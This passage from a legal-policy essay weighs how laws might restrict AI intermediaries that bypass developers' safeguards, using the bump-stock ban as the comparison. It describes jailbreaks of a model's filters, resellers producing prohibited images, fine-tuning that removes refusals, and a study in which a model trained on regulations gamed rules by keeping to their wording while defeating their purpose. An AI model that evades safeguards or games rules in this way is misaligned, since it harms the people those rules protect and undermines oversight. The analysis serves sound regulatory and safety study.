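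According to Microsoft's complaint, OpenAI limited DALL·E's ability to produce violent, hateful or adult pictures by removing the most explicit ones from the training data, and Microsoft added its own filters. The resellers' customers still made thousands of prohibited images. A model trained on few explicit pictures can apparently still combine what it has learned about bodies and faces to produce harmful ones.

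Removal works best for narrow knowledge with few other uses, which a developer can take out without damaging much else. An intermediary also cannot restore the missing knowledge by switching off a filter or borrowing an account. Somebody has to find the material and train the model on it again, which takes more skill and effort than the resellers' customers needed. But for open weights, removal only makes the knowledge harder to restore, because the material usually still exists somewhere and the people the developer was worried about have the strongest reasons to look for it.

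## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Anyone who wants to restore the hacking knowledge that Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro has to train the model again. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on June 9, 2026, still has its hacking knowledge. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has stronger safeguards but is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a few trusted partners could use. A service that defeated Fable 5's safeguards would release an ability the model already had.

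A bump stock adds less to a rifle than it seems to. An ordinary AR-15 leaves the factory without automatic fire, but it already reloads quickly enough to fire 800 rounds a minute, and the stock makes easy what practised shooters can do by hand. An auto sear, by contrast, adds a function that the rifle's own parts cannot perform.

Under one clause of gun law, a temporarily disabled machine gun is still a machine gun. A model whose safeguards block a dangerous ability resembles that disabled gun more than it resembles an ordinary rifle. If a legislature copied the clause into an AI statute aimed at wrappers and resellers, the statute might instead restrict the developer's own product, Fable 5, even before any intermediary was involved.

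Some AI services supply something new. A fine-tuning service can teach a model material it never learned. A wrapper can get more out of an unaltered model by requesting a thousand attempts at a problem and keeping the best one. Such a wrapper is probably the closest match to a bump stock.

### What changes when anyone can do it

Justice Thomas argued that bump stocks made nothing newly possible, because people could already bump fire by hand. An AI intermediary could make the same argument, because skilled users will sometimes get restricted answers without anyone's help. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it suspects no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to "jailbreaks", which are techniques for getting past safeguards.

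How much an easy service adds to the danger depends on what people need besides the model's answer. Suppose 1,000 of a model's users want to do some serious harm, and ten of them can get past the safeguards unaided. With a cheap service that does it for them, all 1,000 can. If the answer is all they need, the number of people able to do the harm rises from ten to 1,000. If using the answer takes further skill that only the original ten have, the service adds almost nothing.

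Fake nude images are the clearest case of AI output that can cause harm without further skill from the user, because the image itself is harmful. Bump stocks were similar, since almost anyone could use one and poor aim matters less when firing into a crowd. A sophisticated cyberattack has usually required more from the attacker than getting an answer from an AI model, but AI agents that carry out the work themselves are changing that.

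Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that separately scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily people can find the technique. A business that packages a known jailbreak makes it easier to use and to find, which raises the last two scores and leaves the first two unchanged. Thomas's point about bump firing by hand is relevant only to the first score, the comparison with existing tools.

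The scale also suggests that banning such businesses would have a limited effect. A jailbreak is often text that anyone can copy for free, unlike the skill of bump firing, so it can spread widely even if nobody sells it.

### Control after the sale

The comparison fails on enforcement, because an AI company can switch off models it hosts, while a rifle maker can't disable guns it has already sold. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within hours Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone. After the bump-stock ban, ATF collected only about 965 of several hundred thousand devices.

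Anthropic could also repair the product. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software flaws. Within about two weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks their technique in more than 99% of cases. Customers did not have to mail anything in, unlike owners of the Akins Accelerator. However, the filter also blocks more harmless requests than before during routine programming.

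Lutnick's order concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so switching off access cut off Americans too. Intermediaries make it harder to sort users by nationality, because the developer may see only a wrapper company's account and not the people using its product. A developer that has published a model's weights has no more control than a gun maker, and may have less, because copying a file is easier than reproducing a bump stock, which takes a factory or some handiwork.

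### Lost property and substitutes

The bump-stock ban took owners' property without compensation. When a regulator shuts down an AI service, customers lose only a subscription, and the seller can refund the unused part. That makes a mistaken AI restriction easier to undo. Owners who had destroyed their bump stocks could not get them back, whereas Anthropic restored Fable 5 after less than three weeks.

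A company that has built its product on the model, or a hospital that has paid to fine-tune one, can still lose a lot. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model is in much the same position as a bump-stock owner. A law against possessing the file would require them to delete it, and officials could not confirm that they had deleted every copy.

Substitutes for restricted gun parts took a year or two to arrive. ATF withdrew its approval of the Accelerator in November 2006 and approved bump stocks without springs 19 months later. The first FRT-15 went on sale 21 months after the bump-stock ban took effect. An AI substitute may already exist when a restriction takes effect. Anthropic found that three less capable models could identify the same flaws as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic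 tested could do that too. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but it was reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, who could have caught a false claim.

A capability that only the newest model has is different, because no substitute exists until another developer trains a comparable model. Restricting intermediaries does the most good during that period.

### Which US agencies have authority

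ATF could stretch an existing statutory definition to cover bump stocks, but no federal statute defines a restricted AI capability or an AI intermediary. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey from the Institute for Law & AI, judged that a robust system for tracking and licensing advanced models "would almost certainly require new legislation". It considered export controls one of the more promising existing powers, and the Commerce Department has since used them twice in ways that bear on intermediaries.

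#### The letter to Anthropic

Lutnick's letter required a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere, or to release them to a foreign national inside the United States. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power.

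He used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence. Commerce sends such letters fairly often about chip equipment for China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. ATF also regulated by private letter, but unlike the Commerce letter, most of its bump-stock letters gave permission.

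The legal difficulty is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Commerce's regulations treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a question and gets an answer has not received the model, because they never see its weights or source code.

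Commerce could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. The Harvard essay responds that the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from this kind of export, even though engineers can laboriously recover the source code from it. The comparison is good but doesn't settle the matter, because Commerce expressly excluded object code and has written no such exclusion for a model's answers.

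Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggested a narrower theory, under which an answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. That theory would suit a case against a reseller who supplies dangerous answers abroad, but it would not easily justify cutting off all foreigners, including those who want help with harmless tasks such as spreadsheets. Legion Legaltech, a company, challenged the order in court on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the judge with little to decide.

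#### The rule on rented chips

Commerce's November 2026 rule on remote access to supercomputing is a closer parallel to the bump-stock ban. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, had advised in 2009 that the controls did not cover providing computing power over the internet, and it reaffirmed this in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). When two senators introduced their version of the Remote Access Security Act, Senator Dave McCormick's office (2025) acknowledged that the 2018 export-control statute did not explicitly address remote access. The bill was still moving through Congress in late July 2026 (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). Commerce then acted under its existing powers, as ATF had in 2018.

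In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security avoided ATF's main mistake by regulating transactions in the chips themselves, which Congress plainly allowed Commerce to control, instead of redefining remote access as an export. Under the rule, a party needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to supply significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The equivalent for ATF would have been to leave bump stocks alone and stop dealers from selling rifles to buyers who they knew would fit one.

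"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, in one data centre or several linked ones. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. A company that resells answers from someone else's model would rarely come near it.

The rule is more open to dispute where the chips are already abroad. A data centre that starts renting significant capacity to a Chinese company needs a licence even if no chip has moved. Commerce can argue that export law counts a change in an item's use or user as a transfer. The owner could reply that it is still using the chips itself, to run the same rental business. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also described some of the bureau's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments as contestable.

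Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to comply, as bump-stock owners did. But the data centres can apply for a licence to continue, which ATF could not offer bump-stock owners.

Commerce is also better protected than ATF was from a ruling like *Loper Bright*. Chief Justice Roberts based that decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, and the 2018 export statute exempts what Commerce does under the statute from the Act's judicial review provisions. A company could still argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, and a criminal defendant could contest its reading of the statute. But Commerce can probably keep a doubtful reading in force for longer than ATF could.

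#### The Federal Trade Commission

Export controls are of little use against a US wrapper company with American customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a stronger claim to authority over such a company because it enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It could act against a reseller that falsely claimed a developer's approval, or a wrapper company that promised safeguards it had switched off.

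The FTC would find it harder to act against a service that truthfully advertises a model without refusals, because the customers get what they paid for. It could call the service unfair, but it would have to show substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid. Such injury is easiest to show when the victims are the customers, but people who misuse AI usually hurt somebody else.

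The FTC has tried to hold an AI company responsible for what users might do with its tool. It accused Rytr, whose writing service could generate unlimited consumer reviews, of supplying the means to deceive people. Rytr settled in December 2024 and accepted a ban on offering such a service. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* recounts that the commission set the order aside a year later, under a chairman who had dissented from it, because the complaint had not stated a violation. Senator Feinstein warned in 2017 that another president could undo an agency's bump-stock ban, and the FTC undid the Rytr order after the administration changed.

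In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under the same law, aimed at companies that distort their models' answers for undisclosed ideological ends. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) objected that the proposal exceeds the commission's authority and violates the First Amendment. Even if the proposal is lawful, it would do little about intermediaries. A service that strips out a developer's restrictions could claim to be correcting the distortion the FTC objects to.

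| Intermediary | Most promising federal authority | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller using stolen keys | Justice Department, under computer-fraud law | Probably does not cover paying customers who break the rules |
| Foreign data centre renting chips to Chinese companies | Commerce, under the November 2026 rule | Applies only to large amounts of computing power |
| Reseller giving foreigners access to a model on US servers | Commerce, by restricting export of the model | Remote use may not be an export |
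| Wrapper that misleads its customers | FTC | Does not cover honest sellers |
| Service that openly removes refusals for Americans | No general authority | Depends on a specific law against the resulting harm |

### Restricting whatever restores the capability

ATF took this position on bump stocks, and the Bureau of Industry and Security now takes it on computing power. The bureau called its November rule "a logical extension of existing controls". The argument is strong for chips. Barring a Chinese company from buying a thousand chips achieves little if it can rent the same thousand across the border. Rules that ban one method by name also leave other methods legal.

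No agency or scholar seems to have proposed a general US rule of this kind for AI intermediaries. Such a rule would cover any service that gave users what the developer had to withhold, whether through a borrowed account, extra instructions or further training of the model.

Such a rule would need to define the capability, and the Fable episode shows how much the definition matters. If the restricted capability was finding the flaws in the Amazon report, other models on the market already had it, and the rule would have restricted them too. If it was hacking at the level of Mythos 5, the researchers' technique had not restored it, by Anthropic's account. ATF had a similar problem because its theory, as Thomas pointed out, also covered ordinary rifles. Computing power is easier to regulate this way because Commerce can measure it.

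### Leaving extension to legislators

People who disagree about much else want Congress to decide. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño opposes a licensing agency for AI but thinks ad hoc export controls may be worse, because a licensing statute would at least bring published reasons and a chance to appeal. The left-leaning Center for American Progress objects in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the president has taken control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress. Rozenshtein finds the government's legal theory at least plausible, but he also wants Congress to set standards and a process.

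The argument concerns developers' releases, so applying it to wrappers and resellers is an extrapolation, though it may be stronger there. According to Reuters, Anthropic's senior technical staff had a meeting at the Commerce Department three days after the order. A small wrapper company could not expect that kind of access. The bump-stock ban also supports the argument, because Congress could have offered owners a licence or a register and ATF could not.

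But Congress may not act. It has not changed the machine-gun definition in the nine years since the Las Vegas shooting, and the House has passed the remote-access bill twice, but it has not become law. A delay of several years matters more when the restricted product changes every few months. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security" and that his bureau already had tools to limit the spread of models, S&P Global (2026) reported.

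The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress could let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of speed, because an agency could act within a day but could not make an emergency order permanent on its own.

### Regulating the base product

California's pistol law applies this idea to guns. According to NSSF (2026), the firearm industry's trade association, since July 1, 2026, dealers there may not sell pistols that a switch can easily convert, with exceptions such as sales to police and private transfers. The bill also required gun businesses to take reasonable measures against the installation of converters, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1127* (2025).

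The case for starting with the developer is in some respects even stronger for AI, because developers are few and know most about what their models can do. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), which does not advocate particular policies, argues that a law works better the more precisely it targets the actor best placed to prevent the harm. For limits on a model's behaviour, that actor will often be the developer.

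They also warn that rules further up the supply chain are less targeted. The Justice Department (2026) objected to California's law because it bans the retail sale of common handguns. In the lawsuit, quoted by CALÓ News, the department argued that anyone could saw off a shotgun, but "surely, this does not mean the State can outlaw shotguns". California can answer that these pistols are unusually easy to convert and that the manufacturer can redesign them.

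AI developers can make misuse of a model harder but cannot yet make it impossible. If a single jailbreak is enough to force a model's withdrawal, no advanced model can stay on the market. Anthropic made this argument in June, and although it was defending its own product, the logic is sound. Developers can meet a duty to maintain reasonable safeguards, like the one in the EU's nudification ban. Under such a duty, however, intermediaries can still cause harm that the developer took reasonable care to prevent.

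### Relying on developers

Anthropic's conduct offers the best evidence for leaving the problem to developers' contracts, customer checks and monitoring. But Anthropic itself also wants a law that would let the government block unsafe releases, so the case for private control alone is an inference from the company's conduct, not a position it holds.

Developers can act much faster than legislators and more precisely than regulators. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it has invited security researchers to report new ones. When it finds an abusive wrapper, it can close that account without affecting the others. It can reopen an account closed by mistake the next day, and the closure doesn't make anyone a felon.

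But the company that decides how serious a problem is also loses money if it withdraws the product. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety by refusing to fix or withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was minor. In June, outsiders could hardly tell who was right, because neither side had published the underlying report. Closing accounts also does little to stop a proxy network that has 20,000 of them, and keeping customers' data for a month somewhat reduces their privacy.

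Private controls mostly work only while a model runs on its developer's servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights can set conditions in the licence, but an intermediary that ignores them can carry on until somebody finds it and sues.

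## Three ways to define a prohibited AI intermediary, tested on the same cases

An intermediary that ignores an open-weight licence breaches a contract. To prohibit such intermediaries by law, a legislature has to define them without including the much larger number of wrappers, resellers and fine-tuning services that do nothing wrong. Existing statutes define what they prohibit by technique, by effect, or by the seller's purpose and marketing.

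### Naming a technique

The machine-gun definition is based on a technique, automatic fire by a single function of the trigger. An AI statute of this type might prohibit businesses from retraining another company's model for their own customers, since a little retraining can remove a model's refusals. A company knows whether it does this, and an inspector can check. The weakness, as bump stocks showed, is that somebody will get the same result another way.

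### Naming an effect

State gun laws based on rate of fire define what they restrict by its effect. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986, which Congress passed to deal with designer drugs, does so in part. The Supreme Court's decision in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) quotes the Act's three tests for an analogue. Its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on one of the two strictest federal lists, it has a similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, or the seller claims or intends that it does. The government accepted in *McFadden* that it had to prove the similar structure and one of the other two tests. The law treats an analogue like a listed drug if the seller intends people to consume it.

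Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", powders with effects similar to cocaine's, to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia. He often labeled them "not for human consumption", borrowing the Act's language. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge was wrong to let the jury convict him without finding that he knew the powders were controlled. Prosecutors can prove knowledge by showing that the seller knew the substance was controlled, even if he did not know what it was. Alternatively, they can show that he knew which analogue he was selling, even if he had never heard of the Act.

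Justice Thomas wrote that opinion nine years before *Cargill*. He accepted the Act's broad wording because Congress had written it. He also answered a vagueness objection partly by pointing out that a knowledge requirement narrows a law and limits prosecutors' discretion. Chief Justice Roberts would have required more knowledge, because he doubted that knowing a drug's identity amounts to knowing that it is controlled. His example was two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, of which only hydrocodone is on the lists. The operator of an AI service could likewise know exactly what its model will answer but not that a law restricts it.

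An AI statute of this type might prohibit any service that makes a model give restricted help or that provides access to users whom the law or the developer excludes.

### Naming purpose and marketing

Section 1201(a)(2) of US copyright law, the ban on trafficking that Microsoft invoked against its resellers, applies to tools and services that get past the digital locks on copyrighted works. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 121* gives the text. A product or service is illegal if it meets any one of these tests:

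- its maker designed or produced it primarily to get past such a lock;
- it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from that;
- its seller, or someone working with the seller, knowingly markets it for that use.

This is much looser than the gun statute's "solely and exclusively" test for single conversion parts, because a minor legitimate use does not exempt a product.

The section has survived a free-speech challenge. In November 1999 Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted DeCSS online, a program that unscrambled DVDs and let people copy the films. Eight studios sued, and Corley argued that computer code is speech. The Second Circuit, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order to take the program down. The court compared DeCSS to a skeleton key and reasoned that Congress had aimed at what the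 program does, regardless of what it might communicate to a reader. A law aimed at what code does must serve a substantial government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, which is a much easier test to pass than the one for laws aimed at the content of speech.

The court contrasted code with a recipe, which does nothing until a person reads it and acts. Retrained weights look a lot like DeCSS, because a computer runs them. Jailbreaks are harder to classify, because they are often ordinary prose, as a recipe is, but a model acts on them directly.

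The larger difficulty is deciding which safeguards to protect. Section 1201 applies regardless of a work's content, so it protects a cartoon and a war documentary in the same way. An AI statute that protected only the safeguards against, say, hacking advice would select its targets by the content of the answers, which gives a challenger a better argument than Corley had. A statute that protected every safeguard would avoid this problem, but it would also use federal penalties to enforce a developer's decision that its chatbot should not swear.

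### Six services

Suppose a legislature has drafted all three statutes, using section 1201's tests for the third but replacing "lock" with "a developer's safeguards or access limits". It tries them on these services:

- An airline's customer-service wrapper tells a developer's model to discuss only bookings.
- A reseller sells ordinary, unaltered access in a country the developer does not serve.
- A fine-tuning platform retrains a model on a hospital's harmless medical records. The model becomes less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and nobody notices.
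- A company advertises a chatbot that "never refuses". It uses a developer's model through a paid account and adds its own instructions.
- A host rents out an open-weight model under a neutral name. Somebody else has trained away its refusals.
- A developer hires a tester to get past its safeguards and report how.

The legislature wants to stop the reseller, the "never refuses" service and the host, and to leave the others alone.

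| Service | Should the law cover it? | Technique | Effect | Purpose and marketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service wrapper | No | No | No | No |
| Reseller in a barred region | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes | Yes, if that is its main business |
| Fine-tuning platform | No | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong), unless the law requires knowledge | No |
| "Never refuses" service | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes, if the claim is true | Yes |
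| Host of an altered model | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes, once it knows | Unclear |
| Authorised tester | No | Yes (wrong), if it retrains the model | Yes (wrong), without an exemption | No |

The technique statute works badly because it outlaws the whole fine-tuning business, including work for customers whose models keep all their safeguards, and misses three services that do no retraining. Banning more techniques would not help much. A ban on relaying other people's requests would catch the reseller, but also every wrapper. A ban on adding instructions would catch the "never refuses" service, but also the airline, because only the wording of their instructions differs. The Analogue Act can exclude caffeine by its chemical structure, but there is no equivalent test for AI services, because the harmless and harmful versions often have the same structure.

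The host is not covered because it did not do the retraining. This situation is common. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, that related to removing safeguards. Only 3,471 held original altered models, while 8,164 held compressed copies. Many of the compressed copies must duplicate one another, but a ban on retraining would still miss most of the people who distribute the results.

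#### The accidental case

An effect statute without a knowledge requirement would punish the fine-tuning platform for an effect it did not intend and may not have been able to see. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) retrained two small models on two collections of harmless questions and answers. In every combination, the retrained model complied with substantially more unsafe requests than before.

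*McFadden*'s knowledge requirement protects the platform, but it also discourages the platform from testing its customers' models, because the results could be used as evidence against it. Courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, though skipping an optional test is a weak example of deliberate ignorance. A legislature would do better to require a reasonable test and punish companies that ignore the result.

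It would then have to specify which test. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a model that its developers had retrained on 1,035 loan decisions. On general safety tests, its refusal rate fell by only four percentage points. But it refused none of the questions meant to draw it into discriminatory lending, and 96% of its answers to them cited characteristics such as sex or religion.

Medical models show how much can depend on the choice. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, put 1,100 dangerous medical questions to 15 models. A general model gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them, while a medical version of it called UltraMedical did so for 61.2%. Another medical version gave unsafe answers to only 4.8%, so retraining on medicine need not make a model much less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found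 that medical training consistently improved UltraMedical's safety but made several other medical models less safe. Because the two studies conflict on UltraMedical, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer could each cite one of them in court.

Even under a single agreed test, results vary by chance. When Fraser and colleagues repeated the same retraining with different random starting points, the share of unsafe requests that one model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. If the legal limit were 78%, the random starting point could determine whether the company had broken the law.

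#### The tester, the reseller and the host

An effect statute needs an exemption for the tester, whose job is to get restricted answers. Section 1201 mostly avoids this problem because it defines circumvention as acting "without the authority of the copyright owner", and a tester hired by the developer has that authority, but an independent critic does not. The section's exemption for security testing requires permission from the computer's owner, while its exemption for encryption research requires, among other things, a good-faith effort to obtain permission. An AI statute should follow the encryption model, because requiring permission would let developers choose their own critics.

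A purpose statute covers a reseller that exists to serve a barred country. It is harder to apply to a reseller that asks its customers no questions and has nine-tenths of them elsewhere, because that reseller has a substantial legitimate business and need not advertise its service to the barred country. The proxy networks that Anthropic described mixed their traffic in much this way, so an effect statute covers them better.

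The host is the hardest case for a purpose statute. Whoever removed the model's refusals clearly meant to remove a safeguard, but the host only rents out models, and this one can still draft emails and summarise contracts. A prosecutor could win by arguing that the host supplies a technology somebody produced to get past safeguards, but the host could also win by arguing that most of its customers use the model for ordinary work.

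*Corley* suggests a fair compromise for hosts and for sites that direct people to them. The trial judge would hold a website liable for linking to DeCSS only with clear and convincing evidence that those responsible for the link knew the program was on the other site and knew it was illegal circumvention technology. The Second Circuit upheld his order. Under a similar test, a host would be liable if it confirmed a credible complaint about a model and kept renting the model out, but not if it had a hundred models and no reason to suspect that one.

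Purpose statutes have a weakness too. Sellers can change their advertising in minutes, so the easiest evidence of purpose would disappear soon after the law took effect. The "never refuses" company might call itself "a flexible assistant for professionals", much as McFadden labelled his powders unfit for consumption. The tests for design and for other uses would still apply, and old advertisements and messages to customers would still be evidence.

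### Restored compared with what?

An effect statute also has to specify a baseline. State gun laws based on rate of fire face the same choice, and AI makes it harder. All the figures below are invented. They show how three versions of a model respond to 100 restricted requests:

| Version | Refuses | Answers | Share of answers that are useful | Useful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own | 95% | 5 | 80% | 4 |
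| Intermediary's | 40% | 60 | 80% | 48 |
| Free open-weight model | 5% | 95 | 20% | 19 |

The intermediary answers 12 times as many requests as the developer's version, so by that comparison it has restored a great deal. Compared with the free model, it has restored nothing and looks rather strict. But if only useful answers count, the intermediary is worse than the free model, with 48 to the free model's 19.

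That last result may soon change. If the next free model gives useful answers 60% of the time, its total rises to 57, more than the intermediary's. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. An illegal service could therefore become legal within a year without changing.

The developer's version can also change. Suppose the developer's model used to refuse 40% of these requests, like the intermediary's, and an update raises that to 95%. A wrapper that still runs the old version with the developer's permission would now appear to have removed a safeguard, even though it removed none.

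The right baseline depends on the law's aim. If the aim is to reduce harm, the free model is the better comparison, because banning a service accomplishes little when its customers can download something worse. Justice Thomas made this point about bump firing by hand, and it is stronger here because downloading a file takes less practice. But if the aim is to make developers' safeguards worth building, the right comparison is the developer's version. Otherwise, one careless release of open weights would legalise every service that removes another developer's safeguards. Whichever baseline a legislature prefers, it should specify that baseline in the law and set a date for the comparison.

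Section 1201 avoids most of this because its test is whether a tool gets past a lock, not whether the public could get the contents elsewhere. The order against Corley stood even though hundreds of other websites were posting DeCSS when he did. That helps prosecutors, but it also lets a purpose statute punish a service that adds nothing to the danger.

### AI as a searcher for loopholes

Gun inventors took well over a year to replace a restricted device, but someone with a capable AI model might find a gap in an AI statute before it takes effect.

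In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested this on 32 simulations of real regulations with later amendments deleted. They trained a fairly small open-weight model to score well under the old rules without telling it to look for loopholes. Its strategies matched 61.25% of the gaps that the deleted amendments had closed. In a simulation of airline ticketing, one plan exploited nine of the ten gaps that airlines had since tried to close, for example by booking a flight through the traveller's real destination and skipping the last leg.

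The model had probably encountered some of these tricks before, since the gaps are public knowledge, but that can't fully explain the result because it also found about half of the loopholes in rules the researchers had invented. Even without training, sampling many answers from the model found 53.75% of the historical gaps, so an evader may need to do little more than sample repeatedly.

More worryingly, new loopholes kept accumulating in five 100-round simulations, even though the system added a rule to close each gap the model exploited. Later plans often used the same trick while complying with the wording of the new rule. AI also wrote these rules, and it often fixed the wording without addressing the underlying mechanism. A good legislative drafter should do better, and the simulations also simplify how institutions respond. But a technique statute invites this kind of repair, because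 lawmakers can respond to each new method by adding it to the list.

Drafters can use the same tools. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, reported that a language model had found an apparently new way to reduce US tax, which they thought could help tax agencies. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) proposes publicly testing every new law, though its prototype still had trouble translating legal rules into a form that a computer could analyse. Liu and colleagues also suggest stress-testing rules before they take effect, with experts checking the results. In ATF's case, a commenter spotted the push-button gap in the draft rule. A legislature can look for such gaps itself rather than rely on commenters, but an evader could exploit any important one it misses.

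### Regulating uses instead

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that the law should generally target what people do with AI and what happens as a result, because rules based on technical features catch harmless systems and miss harmful ones. It cites European rules on genetically modified crops, which applied to plants altered with one laboratory technique. Seed companies switched to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, which may be at least as risky.

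They would allow technical rules as a last resort if rules about uses are impractical, if the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the rule's benefits exceed its drawbacks. They consider fake nude images one candidate for such rules, because the harm is immediate, cheap to cause and hard to reverse.

Wang and colleagues' argument is persuasive against a ban on retraining, which fails in the way they predict, but it does less to settle what to do about intermediaries. A law against hacking punishes the customer who hacks, but a service that sold the means to 10,000 strangers may be the only party the police can find. Wang and colleagues note that the law does not usually hold telephone makers responsible for crimes people plan by telephone. A company that advertises a chatbot without refusals has a weaker claim to that protection, because it can foresee much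 better what some customers want. Purpose statutes fit the argument reasonably well, since they depend on what a seller is trying to do and not on how the software works.

### Drafting against loopholes

A broad standard is the simplest remedy. Words such as "substantially similar" or "reasonable safeguards" cover methods nobody had thought of when the legislature voted. But a broad standard burdens honest companies that cannot tell what it prohibits. A large developer can pay lawyers to advise it, while a two-person wrapper business may drop any feature that looks risky. If the penalties are criminal, a court may also resolve doubts about the standard's meaning in the defendant's favour. A knowledge requirement eases both problems, and civil fines for first violations would also help.

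Delegated lists give more warning of what is prohibited. A legislature can authorise an agency to add services or methods to a list, a power that drug law grants but that ATF lacked over machine guns. A list still lags behind the market, so it works best as a set of clear examples alongside a standard that also covers services and methods not yet listed.

Copyright law instead delegates the power to grant exemptions. Every three years the Librarian of Congress decides which groups of users need a three-year exemption from the ban on getting past digital locks. These exemptions leave a serious gap because they do not apply to the separate ban on supplying tools, so a person may be allowed to open a lock but have no lawful way to buy a tool for it. An AI statute with the same gap could allow a hospital to relax a safeguard that blocks legitimate questions about overdoses, but prohibit any fine-tuning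 service from doing the work. Any exemption for users should also cover the intermediaries they hire.

Expiry dates suit the baseline problem well. If a listed restriction lapses after, say, 18 months unless the agency renews it, the agency has to check whether free models have made it pointless. An expiry date for the whole statute is riskier, because the law would lapse if the legislature deadlocked over renewing it. Congress let the assault-weapons ban lapse in 2004 and never replaced it.

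Finally, a company could ask for an advance ruling on whether its service is lawful. A better system than ATF's private, revocable letters would publish each ruling, let similar companies rely on it, and give everyone time to adjust if the agency reversed it. But evaders could learn from published rulings what to leave out, as they did from ATF's objection to the Accelerator's spring. AI services also change much faster than rifle stocks, so a ruling on the version a company submitted in March may be of little use for the one it sells in June. The agency would therefore have to approve the company's method of testing and correcting its model, and withdraw the approval if the company stopped using that method.
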